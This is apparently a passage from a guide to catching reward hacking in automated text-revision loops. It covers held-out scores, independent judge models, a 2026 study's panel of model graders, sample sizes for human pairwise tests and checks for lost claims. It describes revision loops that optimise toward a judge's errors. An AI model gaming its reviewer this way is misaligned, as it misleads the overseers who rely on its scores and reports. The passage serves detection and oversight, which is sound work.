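The simplest warning sign is a reviewer's score that rises while an independent score does not. Wahi's loops apply this to prompts by raising a warning when the pass rate improves on the training cases but not on held-out cases. For a single text, the loop can save every version and have an independent judge score them all at the end. One round without a rise in the independent score may be noise, but several in a row suggest the loop should have stopped earlier.

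The judge should be a different model, read each version in a new conversation, and have no influence on the loop. If its scores decide which version to return, the loop also selects for the judge's errors, and the final test needs another judge.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 for this purpose. Each model marks every criterion, and the study takes their unanimous verdict as the reference. The individual models agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, scoring 79 to 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement. But the panel uses the same rubric as the judge it checks, so it can detect when the judge misapplies the rubric but not when the rubric omits something. To find omissions, the independent judge must be given the original task and allowed to report faults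 that the rubric doesn't list.

People can find omissions that every model misses. The most useful comparison for them is between the final version and the first draft, shown in random order under neutral names. Comparing the final version with the first revision as well shows whether the later rounds were worth running. Raters should judge each important quality separately, because the patent attorney's agreement with the judge varied so much between qualities.

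Such a test can be fairly small if the improvement is large. With 20 pairs from 20 different texts, the final version has to win at least 15 for the result to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If readers prefer the final version 75% of the time, the test has about a 62% chance of reaching that threshold. With 40 pairs, the final version has to win at least 27, and the chance rises to about 90%. Several readers can compare two versions of a single essay, but their verdict applies only to that essay.

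Readers who compare two polished texts can easily overlook a missing qualification or a changed number. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their system may have introduced such errors despite its restrictions, and they asked readers which paper was better, not whether the two made the same claims. Lost content therefore needs a separate check. A program can list the numbers, citations and quotations in the first draft and report any missing from the last. A person or model can then check the main claims one by one for lost conditions and for new statements that the sources don't support. Some deletions will be improvements, so the check should require a reason for each deletion instead of rejecting them all automatically.
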